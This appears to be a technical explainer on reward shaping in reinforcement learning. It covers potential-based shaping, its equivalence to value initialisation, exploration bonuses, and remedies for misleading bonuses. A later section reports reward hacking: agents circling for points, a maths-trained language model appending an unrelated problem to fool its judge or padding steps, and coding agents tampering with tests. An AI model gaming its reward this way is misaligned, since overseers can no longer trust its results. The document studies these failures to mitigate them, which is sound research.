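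Every potential except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel and the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the shaped return as G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where G is the original return.

The agent's actions do not determine its starting state, so they cannot change Φ(s₀). If the last term is zero, shaping lowers every policy's return from that state by exactly Φ(s₀). The best policy therefore remains the best, and the differences in return between policies stay the same. In a task that never ends, the last term goes to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

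In the visible lock, for example, the potential could be h/20 after h right actions, and zero in the closed room and at the end of the episode. With γ = 1, each right action now gives a reward of 0.05. A wrong action after nine right ones gives a reward of −0.45, which cancels everything the agent has earned so far. The total reward is still 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one.

### The potential at the end of an episode

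In tasks that end, the last term can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with a reward of 0 for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

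The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. This applies even when a time limit ends the episode in a state that has a non-zero potential when the agent passes through it in another episode.

The reward for the number of right actions, which made the blind lock easy in the previous section, is potential-based shaping without this condition. If the potential is the number of right actions so far and γ = 1, each right action earns one point, so the total is the number of right actions. If the potential must return to zero at the end, the final shaping reward cancels these points, and every failed episode totals 0 again. An agent that sees only the total again needs half a million episodes. Shaping that meets the condition can therefore help only an agent that uses the rewards within the episode.

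### Whether other shaping rewards are safe

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

Other shaping rewards can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. In the lock, for example, one point per right action is harmless even if the agent keeps the points, because the key is also the sequence with the most right actions. But the designer has to know this about the lock to be sure that the reward is harmless.

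### The first experiments

Ng and colleagues tested their method on a square grid in which the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, describes the set-up. Every step costs 1. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so the agent makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step. This suggests the potential

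Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares)/0.8,

which estimates the optimal value of each state. Ng and colleagues also tried half of this potential, to see whether a poor estimate would do. The agent learned faster with shaping in these experiments.

In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps to the goal. It rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after the fourth flag. The designer needs to know only the order of the flags and roughly how long the task takes. A second version used a finer estimate of the remaining steps.

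### Shaping as a choice of starting values

In Q-learning with a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial values in the table. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that go through the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with a value of Q₀(s, a) for action a in state s. The second receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

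Each update is proportional to an error, which is the reward plus γ times the best next value, minus the current value. For the first agent, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to this error. For the second, the higher value of the next state adds γΦ(s′), and the higher current value subtracts Φ(s). The errors are equal, so both agents change their values by the same amount. By induction, the two tables always differ by Φ(s).

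This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect rules that depend only on the differences between action values. These include greedy choice, epsilon-greedy and the softmax rule, which favours actions with higher values without always choosing the best. Under these rules, both agents choose each action with the same probability throughout training.

The equivalence explains how a potential that contains no information about the goal can still speed up the search. If Φ is 1 everywhere except at the goal and γ is 0.95, each action that does not reach the goal receives a shaping reward of −0.05. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as starting all values at 1. Koenig and Simmons used that initialization as one of two changes that made Q-learning's search polynomial in deterministic environments.

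Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can leave the agent with an exponential search, so a potential that is too low can also make the search exponential. Grześ reports a related result from Asmuth and colleagues that algorithms such as R-MAX keep their optimistic exploration if each state's potential is at least its optimal value.

### A perfect potential and what it presupposes

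If the potential of every state equals its optimal value V*, the agent no longer has to look ahead. The best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one.

In the visible lock with γ = 1, V* is 1 in the corridor and 0 in the closed room, so shaping with V* gives an immediate reward of 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one. If a greedy Q-learning agent starts with all values at zero and breaks ties at random, each failed episode pushes the value of one wrong action below zero, and the agent never takes that action again. There are 20 such actions, so the agent opens the lock within 21 episodes, compared with an average of 1,048,576 without shaping.

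To define this potential, the designer only has to distinguish the corridor from the closed room, a difference the agent can already see. The shaping reward puts this difference into a form that Q-learning can use.

In the blind lock, by contrast, the state consists of the actions taken so far, and its optimal value is 1 if they match the beginning of the key and 0 otherwise. Calculating this value requires the key, and a designer who already has the key doesn't need to train an agent to find it. Useful potentials draw on partial knowledge of the solution. In Ng and colleagues' grid, for example, the distance to the goal gives a lot of information about which moves are good without specifying the policy.

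Even a perfect potential can fail if the starting values do not suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V*. When all values started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, it has to try every action, possibly several times, before the good ones stand out. Starting at −1, it may settle on whichever bad action it happens to try first, because a small penalty looks better than −1. With values starting at zero it learned quickly, though its performance took longer to become stable. A start just below zero removed that problem, because an optimal action then looked better than an untried one. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its explanation requires a negative number.)

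### Why full-episode returns gain nothing

Some learners get no help from potential-based shaping, on average, even if the potential is perfect. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE can weight each action by the return from that step to the end of the episode. With a potential of zero at the end, the telescoping sum from step t onwards gives

shaped return from t = original return from t − Φ(s_t).

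The subtracted term depends on the state but not on the action taken there. A term of this kind is called a *baseline*, and it does not change the expected gradient. Its expected contribution in state s is

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) Φ(s) = Φ(s) ∇Σ_a π(a|s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0,

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same identity to show that two rewards for training language models, which differ by a shaping term, have the same expected policy gradient.

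The benefit disappears, for example, in the visible lock with the perfect potential. A wrong first action loses 1 immediately, but an agent that tosses a coin at every step will almost certainly lose 1 later even if its first action is right. The expected returns of the two first actions therefore differ by only 1/524,288, the same as without shaping, and the gradient for the first step is still 2^(−21).

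Shaping does change the individual estimates. A baseline reduces noise when it is close to the value of the current policy. For a coin-tossing agent in the lock, that value is nearly zero, so a potential of 1 adds noise. With this potential, the update after a failed episode makes every action the agent took in the corridor less likely, whether it was right or wrong. If the algorithm weights every action by the return of the whole episode, shaping shifts every weight by Φ(s₀), so when Φ(s₀) = 0 each update is the same as without shaping.

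*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, bounding learning time by a measure of how easily epsilon-greedy exploration can find a better policy. In tabular problems, this measure depends on the reward only through the returns of complete policies, so shaping leaves it unchanged. The paper notes that this may seem surprising, since shaping has worked well in practice. One explanation, based on Wiewiora's result, is that an agent that updates its value estimates one step at a time is sensitive to where those estimates start, which a comparison of complete returns does not capture.

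### Learners that look only a few steps ahead

Shaping can help learners that *bootstrap*, or update one estimate from another instead of waiting for the end of the episode. Q-learning does this after every action, so the shaping reward for an action affects its estimate immediately, while the later rewards that would cancel it reach the estimate only gradually.

Policy-gradient methods can also shorten their look-ahead. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes a widely used algorithm that shapes the reward with an estimated value function as the potential, then discounts the shaped rewards by an additional factor λ per step. The shaping cancels out as before when λ = 1, but when λ = 0 the algorithm evaluates an action only by its immediate shaped reward.

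An agent that tosses a coin for each action in the visible lock has a gradient of 1/4 for the first step when λ = 0 and the potential is perfect. This is more than 500,000 times larger than 2^(−21). The gradient halves with each later step, because the agent reaches each step half as often as the one before. The agent therefore learns the first actions quickly, which makes later steps easier to reach.

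The drawback is that the agent depends on the potential being accurate. The telescoping proof requires the learner to discount at the same rate as the shaping formula, so it doesn't apply when λ is below 1, and a short-sighted agent will follow a misleading potential to a bad policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) mentions a robotics study in which a good value function allowed the agent to ignore all later rewards. When the value function was too inaccurate, the agent had to look further ahead again.

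### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measured the benefit of shaping by how far ahead an agent has to look to choose correctly. A task has a *reward horizon* of H if two conditions hold:

- In every state that the optimal policy can visit, the agent can find the best next action by considering only the next H steps.
- The random variation in the returns over those H steps is not too large compared with the gap between the best policy and its competitors.

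Unlike the effective horizon, this measure does not depend on how well random play does after those steps. In the 20-step lock, the reward horizon is 20 without shaping and 1 with the perfect potential.

The HORIZON_LEARN algorithm takes H as given. When it reaches a state it hasn't solved, it tries every H-step policy from there several times. It permanently adopts the first action of the policy with the best average return, then moves on to the next state. It stops after enough episodes in a row have passed only through solved states.

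The number of episodes grows exponentially with H but does not depend on the total number of states in the task. It grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states the optimal policy is likely to visit. In a deterministic task, these are the states along one path. Suppose a shaping reward in the visible lock signals progress every five steps. HORIZON_LEARN then tries at most 2^5 = 32 sequences from each of 20 states, or 640 in total, since it needs to try each sequence only once when nothing is random. Without shaping, it would have to try 1,048,576 sequences from the first state alone.

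Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They delayed a shaping reward that had worked well before by giving its average only once every 5 or 15 actions. The table shows the first episode in which the walker averaged at least 11 metres over ten runs.

| Shaping reward | Episodes to reach 11 metres |
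|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

Longer delays slowed learning, as the theory predicts, but far less than exponentially. The task reward was the distance walked, so even poor attempts earned different rewards, and the agent always had those differences to guide its search.

### Shaping an exploration bonus

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked how far prior knowledge can reduce the exploration needed by an agent that already explores well. In the worst case, even optimistic algorithms have to visit every state, but a hint about where the reward lies could let the agent skip most of them.

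The hint is an estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value of each state. The estimate can be wrong, but there must be some number β ≥ 1 for which the true value never exceeds βṼ(s). The algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, scales the bonus for rarely tried actions by Ṽ, so the agent explores unpromising states less. It also caps its own estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). The task reward stays the same and the bonus shrinks with experience, so the method can still find the best policy without relying on a telescoping sum.

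The cap lets the agent ignore whole regions. Suppose the best policy earns 0.8 from a junction and, under the cap, turning right can earn at most 0.3. After a few attempts, the agent knows where the right turn leads, its estimate for that action drops below 0.8, and it stops turning right. It then never visits states it can reach only by that turn. This takes at most on the order of (β × the largest Ṽ)²/Δ² attempts, where Δ is the gap between the two values, here 0.5.

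Gupta and colleagues bound the *regret*, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over T episodes. Leaving out logarithms, the leading term is

Hβ × (largest Ṽ) × √(S′AT),

where A is the number of actions and S′ counts only the states that the hint does not rule out. The other term grows only logarithmically with T. According to the leading term, a hint that rules out half of the states also halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average shortfall. The factor β × (largest Ṽ) replaces a second factor of H in the standard bound they compare with, which is a further saving if the episode is long and the total reward small.

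The experiments ran the algorithm in deterministic mazes with a reward only at the goal. Each state's hint was its true optimal value multiplied by a random factor, which made the hints imperfect. Using both the cap and the scaled bonus generally worked best, and the cap usually contributed more than the bonus. The hint helped most in a maze where the agent started between two corridors, only one of which led to the goal. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads in the same direction.

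Moderate errors in the hint made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors. The algorithm could also choose β during training from a list of candidates, with little loss unless β was large.

These experiments favour shaping because the hints come from the true solution. In the blind lock, setting a cap low enough to rule out wrong sequences would again require knowing the key. If the cap is too low on the right path, the assumption fails and the agent may rule out the only sequence that earns the reward.

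### Tests with neural networks

Jeon and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The policy controlled ten leg joints to make the robot run at a commanded speed and turning rate. They compared three rewards: a basic reward for following the command smoothly, the basic reward plus direct bonuses for good posture, and the basic reward plus those bonuses converted into potentials. The bonuses encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and a symmetrical leg position.

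Over ten runs each, all three versions reached a similar level within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher basic reward. Its variance between runs was also lower, at 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct bonuses and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

The small gain in speed is not surprising, because the basic reward already measured at every step how well the robot was following the command, so there was no long search to shorten. The training algorithm, PPO, also learned its own value function, which can absorb the potential.

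Potential-based shaping had a clearer advantage when the researchers varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its normal value. A high weight on direct bonuses made the robot pursue good posture at the expense of running, but the weight mattered much less with potentials. Even at the normal weights, direct bonuses kept the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, close to the target, compared with 0.639 metres with potentials.

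The researchers set γ to 1 in the shaping formula because training was unstable otherwise, but PPO discounted rewards by 0.99 per step. Because of this mismatch, the sum of the discounted shaping rewards no longer telescopes completely. It leaves the direct bonus at about a hundredth of its weight, so the best policy can change, but probably not by much.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' MiniGrid tasks, reward shaping typically changed DQN's training time more than PPO's. This fits the argument about look-ahead, since DQN bootstraps after every step, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

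### Adding a constant to the potential

In theory, adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state does not change how policies rank, but Müller and Kudenko found that it can determine whether an agent learns at all. They add b/(γ − 1) to each potential, which raises the shaping reward by b on every step except the last.

If all values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. A good potential can therefore fail to help if the task reward or the starting values put the shaped rewards of all actions on the same side of this threshold. If the task gives a constant reward r per step, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r corrects for both.

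One experiment tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 on a grid with a reward only at the goal. For each starting value, the agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching b. When every step gave a reward of −1, some runs with the matching b succeeded quickly and others never did.

Those failures come from the end of the episode, where the potential must be zero. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, the constant is −20, so it adds 20 to the reward for any move that ends the episode, including one that runs into the time limit. An agent that values the future correctly treats a reward of 20 now as equal to 1 per step forever, but an agent that has just started learning takes only the 20 into account.

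The effect also appeared with DQN. In Cart Pole, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, shaping with the pole's angle sped up learning when b was zero or negative. With a positive b, the agent hardly learned to balance the pole. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of -1 and a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. It did best with b = 1, which cancels the step penalty.

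Discounting can also turn a reward for progress into a penalty. With the potential h/20 in the visible lock and γ now set to 0.9, the first right action earns 0.045, the tenth earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.45 = 0, and the eleventh earns −0.005. Müller and Kudenko show that any smoothly varying potential gives a reward with the wrong sign for some small changes. Their experiments use potentials that grow exponentially with progress, so that each step forward raises the potential enough to outweigh the discount.

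### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns, for example by using the agent's latest value estimates. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods of this kind. The main result comes from Devlin and Kudenko, who showed in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if the shaping reward is

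F = γΦ_(k+1)(s′) − Φ_k(s),

where Φ_k is the potential in use when the agent leaves s and Φ_(k+1) the one in use when it arrives in s′. The agent adds the potential of s′ on arrival and subtracts the same number when it leaves, so the two cancel. The potential must still be zero at the end of the episode. A learned potential won't meet this condition by itself, so the programmer has to enforce it.

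Many algorithms store experience and learn from it again later, which can break the pairing. Suppose a state had a potential of 0.2 when the agent stood still in it, and the potential has since risen to 0.8. With γ = 1, a program that updates only the arrival term would assign a reward of 0.6 for doing nothing. Recalculating both terms with the current potential avoids this, but the agent's reward then changes whenever the potential does. Bahrpeyma points out that the theory does not cover how well a neural network learns when its reward keeps changing in this way.

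The guarantee is also harder to interpret if the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, because the proof then applies to a larger process that includes the learner's state and does not automatically carry over to the original task. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds in its simple form either, because fixed starting values cannot reproduce a potential that keeps changing.

Exploration bonuses are especially hard to add without changing the best policy, because they change constantly and usually aren't potential-based. Forbes and colleagues developed methods that give the agent a bonus for novelty and subtract all of it by the end of the episode. Bahrpeyma reports that such corrections did no better on Montezuma's Revenge than exploration without shaping. ADOPS, a later method from Forbes's group, adjusts the bonus only where it would make a worse action look better than the best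 one, and it kept the benefit of the bonus in that game. It makes these adjustments using the agent's own estimates of which actions are best for the task.

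## When added rewards teach the wrong thing

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it limits what a designer can reward. Many designers instead add bonuses directly, such as a point for every checkpoint or every metre of progress. These bonuses can shorten the search because the agent collects them often in early episodes, when it almost never earns the terminal reward. For the same reason, if the actions that earn the bonus differ from those that complete the task, the agent learns the ones that earn the bonus first.

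### Going round in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It was rewarded on half of each circle and was not penalised on the other half, and a bicycle is very stable on a circle of the right size.

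Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained toward a goal 1,000 metres away, with no penalty for moving away from it. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres back. After 17 laps, the agent has collected more of this reward than it would by riding to the goal, and it can keep circling for more.

Discounting does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose an agent starts at a junction from which a 20-step route leads to a terminal reward of 1. A four-step loop leads back to the junction and pays a bonus of 0.05 at the end of each lap. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, going straight to the goal is worth

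0.99^19 ≈ 0.83,

while looping forever is worth

0.05 × (0.99^3 + 0.99^7 + 0.99^11 + …) = 0.05 × 0.99^3/(1 − 0.99^4) ≈ 1.23.

The best policy is therefore to avoid the goal forever, even though the bonus is only a twentieth of the terminal reward. Going to the goal is better only if the bonus is below about 0.034.

A time limit doesn't remove the incentive either. If the episode ends after 100 steps and the agent can observe how many steps remain, its best plan, worth about 1.05, is to go round the loop 20 times and reach the goal on the last step.

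Even a bonus too small to change the best policy can make that policy harder to learn. With a bonus of 0.01, looping forever is worth only 0.25. But if there are two actions at every step, an agent choosing at random completes the four-step loop about once in 16 attempts and the 20-step route about once in a million. It will probably learn to loop long before it first reaches the goal, and it will try other actions less often as it gets better at looping.

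A potential-based bonus can't make looping the best policy. To reward the agent with 0.05 for returning to the junction, the designer sets the junction's potential to 0.05/0.99, or 0.0505, and every other state's potential to zero. The agent then gains 0.05 whenever it enters the junction and loses 0.0505 whenever it leaves. Looping forever is worth −0.0505 and going straight to the goal is worth 0.776. The difference is 0.826, the same as without the bonus.

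With some potentials, the agent earns a reward for each lap. If the junction had a potential of −10, a lap would earn about 0.39. But the discounted shaping rewards on the way to the goal would add up to 10, the same total as looping forever, and the agent would also earn the terminal reward. Ng and colleagues attributed several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based.

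Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, recreated the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned a bonus of 1. With their discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses on a direct route of 38 moves add up to about 32, while alternating between right and left forever earns about 50. The agent's performance got worse during training because it discovered a cycle of this kind.

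The same thing can happen when the designer uses an existing score as the reward. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle through three point-scoring targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

### Following a slope away from the goal

A reward can also rank the right solution highest and still lead the search away from it, as in the standard example, the *trap function*. Suppose the key of the 20-step lock is 20 lefts and earns 40 points, while every other sequence earns one point for each right. From almost any starting sequence, an agent that keeps making small changes that raise its score ends up at 20 rights, which differs from the key at every step.

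The (1+1) EA, a simple evolutionary algorithm, soon reaches the 20 rights. From then on, it finds the key only if it flips all 20 actions at once, which has a probability of (1/20)^20. It needs about 20^20, or 10^26, tries on average, compared with 524,288.5 for a blind search without repeats. For n actions, Droste and colleagues give about n^n tries for this algorithm, which is also the longest it takes on any function of n-bit strings. A local search that changes one action at a time never leaves the 20 rights once it reaches them.

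A policy-gradient agent has the same problem. If it starts out equally likely to go left or right at every step, the points for going right push each parameter towards right with a gradient of 1/4. The 40 points for the key push the other way with a gradient of 0.00002, about 13,000 times weaker. By the time the agent goes right 90% of the time, its chance of playing the key in an episode has fallen from one in a million to one in 10^20. If only the key were rewarded, the agent would have kept choosing at random and probably found it within a few million episodes.

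A reward that is always wrong in the same way still carries information. An agent that suspects the reward is misleading can try each sequence together with its opposite, which takes at most twice as many episodes as the corresponding problem with accurate hints. Droste and colleagues therefore also studied a harder version, in which the key can be any sequence but the points always lead to 20 rights. The points then give no information about where the key is, and the best possible search needs 524,288.5 episodes on average, the same as without them. A misleading reward doesn't hurt a search that ignores it, but most learning algorithms have no way to detect that they should ignore it.

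Designers can create milder traps by accident. If a warehouse robot earns a bonus for reducing its straight-line distance to a dock on the far side of a wall, it will drive up to the wall and stay there. If the bonus is potential-based, the theorem guarantees that driving round the wall is still the best policy, but not that the robot will find it sooner.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

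Sometimes the reward is a measurement that the agent can manipulate. *Reward hacking* is the general name for gaining reward in ways the designer did not intend. Under the definition in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a change of policy induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the training reward but lowers it under the intended reward. This definition also covers an agent that abandons the goal to keep collecting reward in a loop.

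Added rewards can easily teach a language model the wrong thing because the reward often comes from a second model. A *process reward model* is trained to score each step of a written solution. It can give feedback even when the final answer is wrong, but its scores are predictions and can be wrong themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

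*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) documents several such failures in training a language model with 7 billion parameters on maths problems. In one set of runs, a judge checked each step of a solution, and its verdict on the whole solution was the reward. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The model had learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one it could solve, which the judge graded instead.

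Here the reward was still a single number per solution, so the weakness was the judge, not the density of the reward. A judge that gave a verdict without checking individual steps was also vulnerable. Training with it went smoothly until about step 400, then suddenly collapsed.

Other failures came from rewarding the steps themselves. One version of the reward gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. The model learned to split simple calculations into many small steps. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270. One wrong step lowers the share of correct steps by 5.3 percentage points in the 19-step solution and 2.6 in the 39-step one.

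The training method can magnify small differences like this. It generates 16 solutions to each problem and divides the differences between their rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. If all 16 receive the same verdict, the step scores alone determine which solutions training reinforces, even when those scores differ by only a hundredth of a point.

Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which produced the opposite behaviour. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, but a solution written as a single step could earn 1, so the model put everything into one step.

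How an algorithm combines step rewards also matters. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that summing them is a primary cause of this kind of hacking, and that using the minimum of the future rewards greatly reduces it. If every step looks plausible and scores 0.9, ten steps add up to 9 and twenty to 18, so a model can raise its total by adding unnecessary steps. The minimum is 0.9 in both cases, and an extra step can't raise it.

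Terminal rewards can be exploited too. GenProg, an evolutionary program for repairing software, had to eliminate sorting errors in a list and did so by cutting the list short. An agent that writes code can also pass the tests without solving the task, for example by tampering with them.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared two rewards for writing code. One was given only if the program passed all the tests, and the other was proportional to the number of tests passed. Models exploited both. They started slightly later with the proportional reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the amount of hacking was almost the same by the end of training.

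A plausible reason for the small delay is that partial credit reduces a cheating attempt's advantage over the group average. Suppose one of 16 attempts cheats and earns 1. If the other 15 earn nothing, the cheating attempt is 0.94 above the average. If they earn 0.5 each for the tests they pass honestly, it is only 0.47 above. In the experiment, the first 50 hacks did have a smaller advantage over other attempts under the graded reward.

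### Remedies and their costs

The table returns to the agent at the junction and shows what three policies are worth under different bonuses for completing the loop.

| Bonus | Straight to the goal | One loop, then the goal | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.794 | 0 |
| 0.05 every time | 0.826 | 0.842 | 1.231 |
| 0.05, potential-based | 0.776 | 0.743 | −0.051 |
| 0.02 every time, after fading | 0.826 | 0.813 | 0.492 |
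| 0.05, once per episode | 0.826 | 0.842 | 0.049 |

Potential-based shaping requires the designer to turn advice into a potential, which is awkward when the advice is about actions, such as "go right or down". Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to automate this by having the agent learn a potential from the advice while it learned the task. On their grid, the agent learned much faster than without advice, and they argued that the method could not change the best policy.

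Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in that argument. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it can change which action looks best unless the agent corrects for it. The original proof corrected for the potential's starting value, but the potential keeps changing, so the agent has to correct for its current value. On a two-by-two grid with advice that led away from the goal, the original method failed to settle on the best policy. The corrected method succeeded, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with none.

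A designer can also fade out the bonus during training. If the bonus at the junction falls steadily from 0.05 to zero over 100 episodes, looping forever stops being the best policy after about 33 episodes. The agent may take longer to change its behaviour, because its value estimates still reflect the old bonus.

Behboudian and colleagues proposed PIES, which gradually reduces the influence of the advice without changing the reward. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice, and it chooses actions using a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls linearly to zero over C episodes. Good advice sped up learning on the large grid and a pole-balancing task, and the agent still found the best policy on the small grid when the advice was bad.

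Choosing how fast to fade the advice is difficult. On the small grid, the best value of C was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, the two ends of the range tested. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose between them in advance. If the advice disappears before the agent has found the terminal reward, the agent faces the original search problem again.

Capping the total bonus per episode also limits the damage. If the added rewards in an episode always total between 0 and B, the policy that is best with the bonus falls short of the best possible task return by at most B. If it fell short by more, the best policy for the task would earn a higher total reward even without collecting any bonus.

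If the agent at the junction can collect the bonus only once per episode, it still gets the most total reward by going round once before heading for the goal. This detour lowers its task return from 0.826 to 0.794, about 4%. The agent must also observe whether it has already collected the bonus. Otherwise the same state can have different values, and the agent may keep returning for a reward it can no longer get.

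A cap on the bonus is much less useful if the bonus can still be as large as the terminal reward, or if the agent never earns the terminal reward. In Rahman and colleagues' maths experiments, the reward could not exceed 1, but the model earned that maximum for worthless solutions. A cap also does not fix a reward that increases in the wrong direction. In the trap function, the key already has the highest reward, but the agent still moves away from it.

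A designer can give the bonus only when the agent also succeeds at the task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method that makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the code. But in the 20-step lock, a bonus like this would be zero until the agent had already found the key, so it could not help with the search.

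The designer can instead give the bonus on every attempt and measure success separately. If the reward rises while accuracy on test problems falls, that is a clear warning that the bonus is teaching the wrong thing. Before the first success, however, accuracy is zero whether the agent is making progress or not, so this check is least informative when the agent depends most on the bonus. It also requires a reliable way to measure success, which may take a lot of resources or be easy to fool.

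A learned reward can be exploitable and still be useful, since some exploits are simple to fix once noticed. Rahman and colleagues stopped the model from appending extra problems by accepting only solutions with a single final answer and nothing after it. With this rule, the model trained on the judge's verdicts averaged 47.4% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the correct answers.

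### Accepting some bias

Designers often use a bonus even though they know it may change the best policy. Jeon and colleagues point out that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simple bonuses that are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. It can be reasonable to give up 4% of the return to avoid waiting for a million episodes, especially if the task reward only roughly describes what the robot should do.

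How much harm a bonus does also depends on the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a direct bonus on balancing a pole on a cart, paying the agent whenever it pushed the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Holding the pole upright earns no bonus, so the agent has a reason to let it wobble. But the task is to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible, and an endless cycle of small corrections achieves that. The direct bonus did much less harm here than on the grid, where the same kind of cycle kept the agent from the goal.

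The argument for accepting bias assumes that the designer has some idea of how large the bias is. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. It focused on the rewards that define the driving task, before any shaping. A designer would measure the bias of an added bonus against such a reward, which may itself be wrong.

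## Starting closer to the reward

A designer can also shorten the search without changing the reward, by changing where episodes begin. Suppose the agent starts the 20-step lock after 19 right actions. If it chooses the last action at random, it earns the reward in half of its episodes. Once it has learned that action, the designer moves the start back by one step, and the agent again has one unknown action to find. It needs two episodes per step on average, or 40 for the whole lock, instead of 1,048,576. This works even in the blind lock, because the final reward now depends on a single unknown action.

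The drawback is that someone has to put the agent into states it could not reach by itself. These states usually come from a recording of a successful attempt. For the lock, such a recording already contains the rewarded action sequence, so the agent could replay it. Moving the start back is useful when replaying is not enough, either because the environment involves chance or because the recording is worse than the best possible policy.

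### Working backwards from a demonstration

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) turns this idea into a training algorithm for video games. The algorithm uses one recorded game, with the complete game state saved at every moment.

1. Set a reset point near the end of the recording.
2. Each of many parallel workers picks a moment at random from a short stretch ending at the reset point and restores the saved game there.
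3. The agent's network has a memory, so the worker first feeds it the part of the recording just before that moment. The algorithm does not train on this part.
4. The agent plays on with its current policy. The episode counts as a success if it scores at least as many points from there as the demonstrator did.
5. A central program updates the policy with a standard method such as PPO, using only the game's own score.
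6. If at least 20% of the episodes succeed, the program moves the reset point back. Otherwise it leaves it where it is.
7. Training ends when the reset point reaches the start of the game.

The agent gets no reward for copying the demonstrator, so it is free to do better.

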